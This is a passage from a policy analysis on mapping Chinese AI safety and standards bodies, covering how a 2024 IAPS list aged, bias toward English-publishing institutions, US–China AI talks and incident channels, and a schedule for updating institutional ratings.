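The talks themselves raise similar problems with language. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's report of the agreement uses only "artificial intelligence". The two governments also count the meetings differently. The American side called the November talks the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global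 governance*, but China's commerce ministry had already announced a first dialogue in September. A researcher using only one side's documents could get the start date wrong by two months.

#### Bodies that are easy to see

Researchers abroad find it easiest to study organisations that publish in English or send people to conferences. The Tsinghua and Beijing institutes are on the IAPS list partly because they took part in international events. That may well make them good partners, but it is weak evidence of how much power they have in China.

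Suppose ten bodies matter equally, and five of them publish in English. If a mapmaker finds 80% of those five and 40% of the others, the map will show four bodies that publish in English and two that don't. Those that publish in English would make up two-thirds of the map but only half of the total. Counting how often each body appears in English articles would probably overstate their share even more.

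The same thing happens with opinions. Around the May summit, AI Safety in China collected the views of specialists at Tsinghua, Fudan University and a foreign policy think tank, who were open to cooperation on cyberattack, loss of control and AI incidents. The newsletter notes that these views are not official policy, though they influence the domestic debate. WG9's vice-chairs from the police ministry's research institute and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center may have more influence on the tests that companies eventually face, but their views are much harder to find.

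#### Ageing: the 2024 list two years later

IAPS finished its list in October 2024, so it offers a good test of how quickly a map goes out of date.

| Body recommended in 2024 | What had changed by late 2026 | Is the advice still good? |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Added frontier safety to its benchmark and gained a vice-chair in WG9 | Yes, but ask what it has actually tested |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Published red lines with Concordia AI, and its director now chairs WG9 | Yes, and it has become important for standards too |
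| TC260 | Created WG9 and published two more versions of its framework | Yes, but WG9 is now the place to start |
| Tsinghua's governance institute | Tsinghua became a member of CnAISDA and provides its address | Probably, for unofficial exchanges |
| Beijing Academy | Joined CnAISDA | Probably, though its frontier-risk work has drawn less notice than the Shanghai laboratory's |

None of the five recommendations has become plainly wrong, which is a good result after two years.

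The list is outdated mainly because it lacks later developments. CnAISDA and WG9 did not exist in October 2024, and the commerce ministry had not yet proposed controls on frontier models. IAPS also named two standards groups, SC42 and CESA, as possible later partners. SC42 still works mostly on how well AI performs, so at least that part of the forecast has yet to come true.

The maps' descriptions of institutions also went out of date faster than their lists of names. IAPS wrote that safety was not the Shanghai laboratory's stated focus, but nine months later the laboratory published thresholds at which developers should stop. Anyone using an old map can probably trust that an institution still exists, but should recheck what it does.

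### Would better maps help if trust is lacking?

A sceptic could say that mapping these institutions addresses the wrong problem. In 2024 China sent every agency on Sheehan's list to Geneva. The talks led later that year to an agreement on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, but the governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years. Choosing better counterparts could hardly have prevented that gap, since the relevant agencies had already met.

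Relations were still poor in late 2026. On 1 December China's commerce ministry accused Washington of trying to suppress Chinese AI by restricting advanced chips and access to computing power abroad, according to HK01's *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*. Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted by AI Safety in China, thinks both sides may become less secure by seeking security through technological advantage. She also says China would not accept a passive role in risk assessments that the United States defines alone. If she is right, even a Chinese laboratory with excellent testers might be unable to use an American test.

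But leaders can agree on something and still have nobody to carry it out. Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

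The incident channel has the same weakness. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements left out who would staff it and what would happen after an alert. Suppose an American laboratory discovers that attackers are using a Chinese open-weight model against hospitals. CNCERT could understand the warning but not recall the weights, and the security ministries might know the most about the attackers but be the least willing to talk. A map can't create trust among the people involved, but it can show before an emergency that a single point of contact will not be enough.

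The sceptic seems right about whether talks happen and how far they go, but the reply is stronger for narrow tasks once both governments want them done. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, also quoted in the newsletter, calls a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and suggests narrow tasks instead, including exchanges on how to evaluate models and parallel exercises on AI incidents. She worries that one side could mistake a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. To prevent that, each side would need only enough trust to believe the other's warning and a competent person to receive it.

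Sheehan expects the most important action to be domestic for now. Two of the uses above, forecasting new rules and choosing what to read, don't depend on trust between governments.

### Keeping a map current

Updating a map takes less work than making one, as long as the mapmaker decides beforehand what would change a rating. Otherwise every speech looks important. The following schedule covers the main sources of change:

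| What to check | How often | What should change a rating |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts and guides from TC260 and WG9 | Every week | A test or pass mark for a frontier risk |
| CAC rules and filing notices | Every two months | A frontier-risk test in the filing, or a service stopped because of a dangerous ability |
| The export catalogue | Every month until the rules are final, then every three months | A refused licence, an end to automatic licensing or a named test laboratory |
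| Models from leading developers | At each major release | A delay or change that the developer attributes to a particular body or rule |
| US–China talks | After each meeting of leaders or delegations | A named agency with staff and authority to answer alerts |
| Senior posts and reorganisations | Every six months | A new legal power, a new superior or a transfer of specialist staff |

TC260 needs weekly checks. In summer 2026 it gave the public only two weeks to comment on its guide to agent interaction, so a monthly check could have missed the whole period. The next date for the talks is 14–15 December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*.

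Each update should change only the rating that the new evidence concerns. A minister's speech about loss of control can raise the ministry's rating for attention to frontier risk, but it doesn't give the ministry any new power to block a release. The mapmaker should keep the old rating beside the new one, with the date and reason for the change, so that readers can see whether the institution changed or the mapmaker corrected an error.

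Missing evidence should count too. The mandatory standards on AI companions and agents and the final export controls could arrive around spring 2027. A delay of a few months would mean little, but a standard still in draft a year later should lower expectations of the bodies drafting it. It also makes sense to trust a rating less if nobody has checked it for six months.

The commerce ministry's rating for open-weight releases, for example, would have been low before October 2026, because the ministry had no published rule on them. The draft controls justify a medium rating with medium confidence, since they require a licence but make approval automatic. The rating should rise to high if the ministry refuses to license a dangerous model and the developer obeys. It should return to low if the final rules leave out model weights, even if the ministry often speaks about safety.
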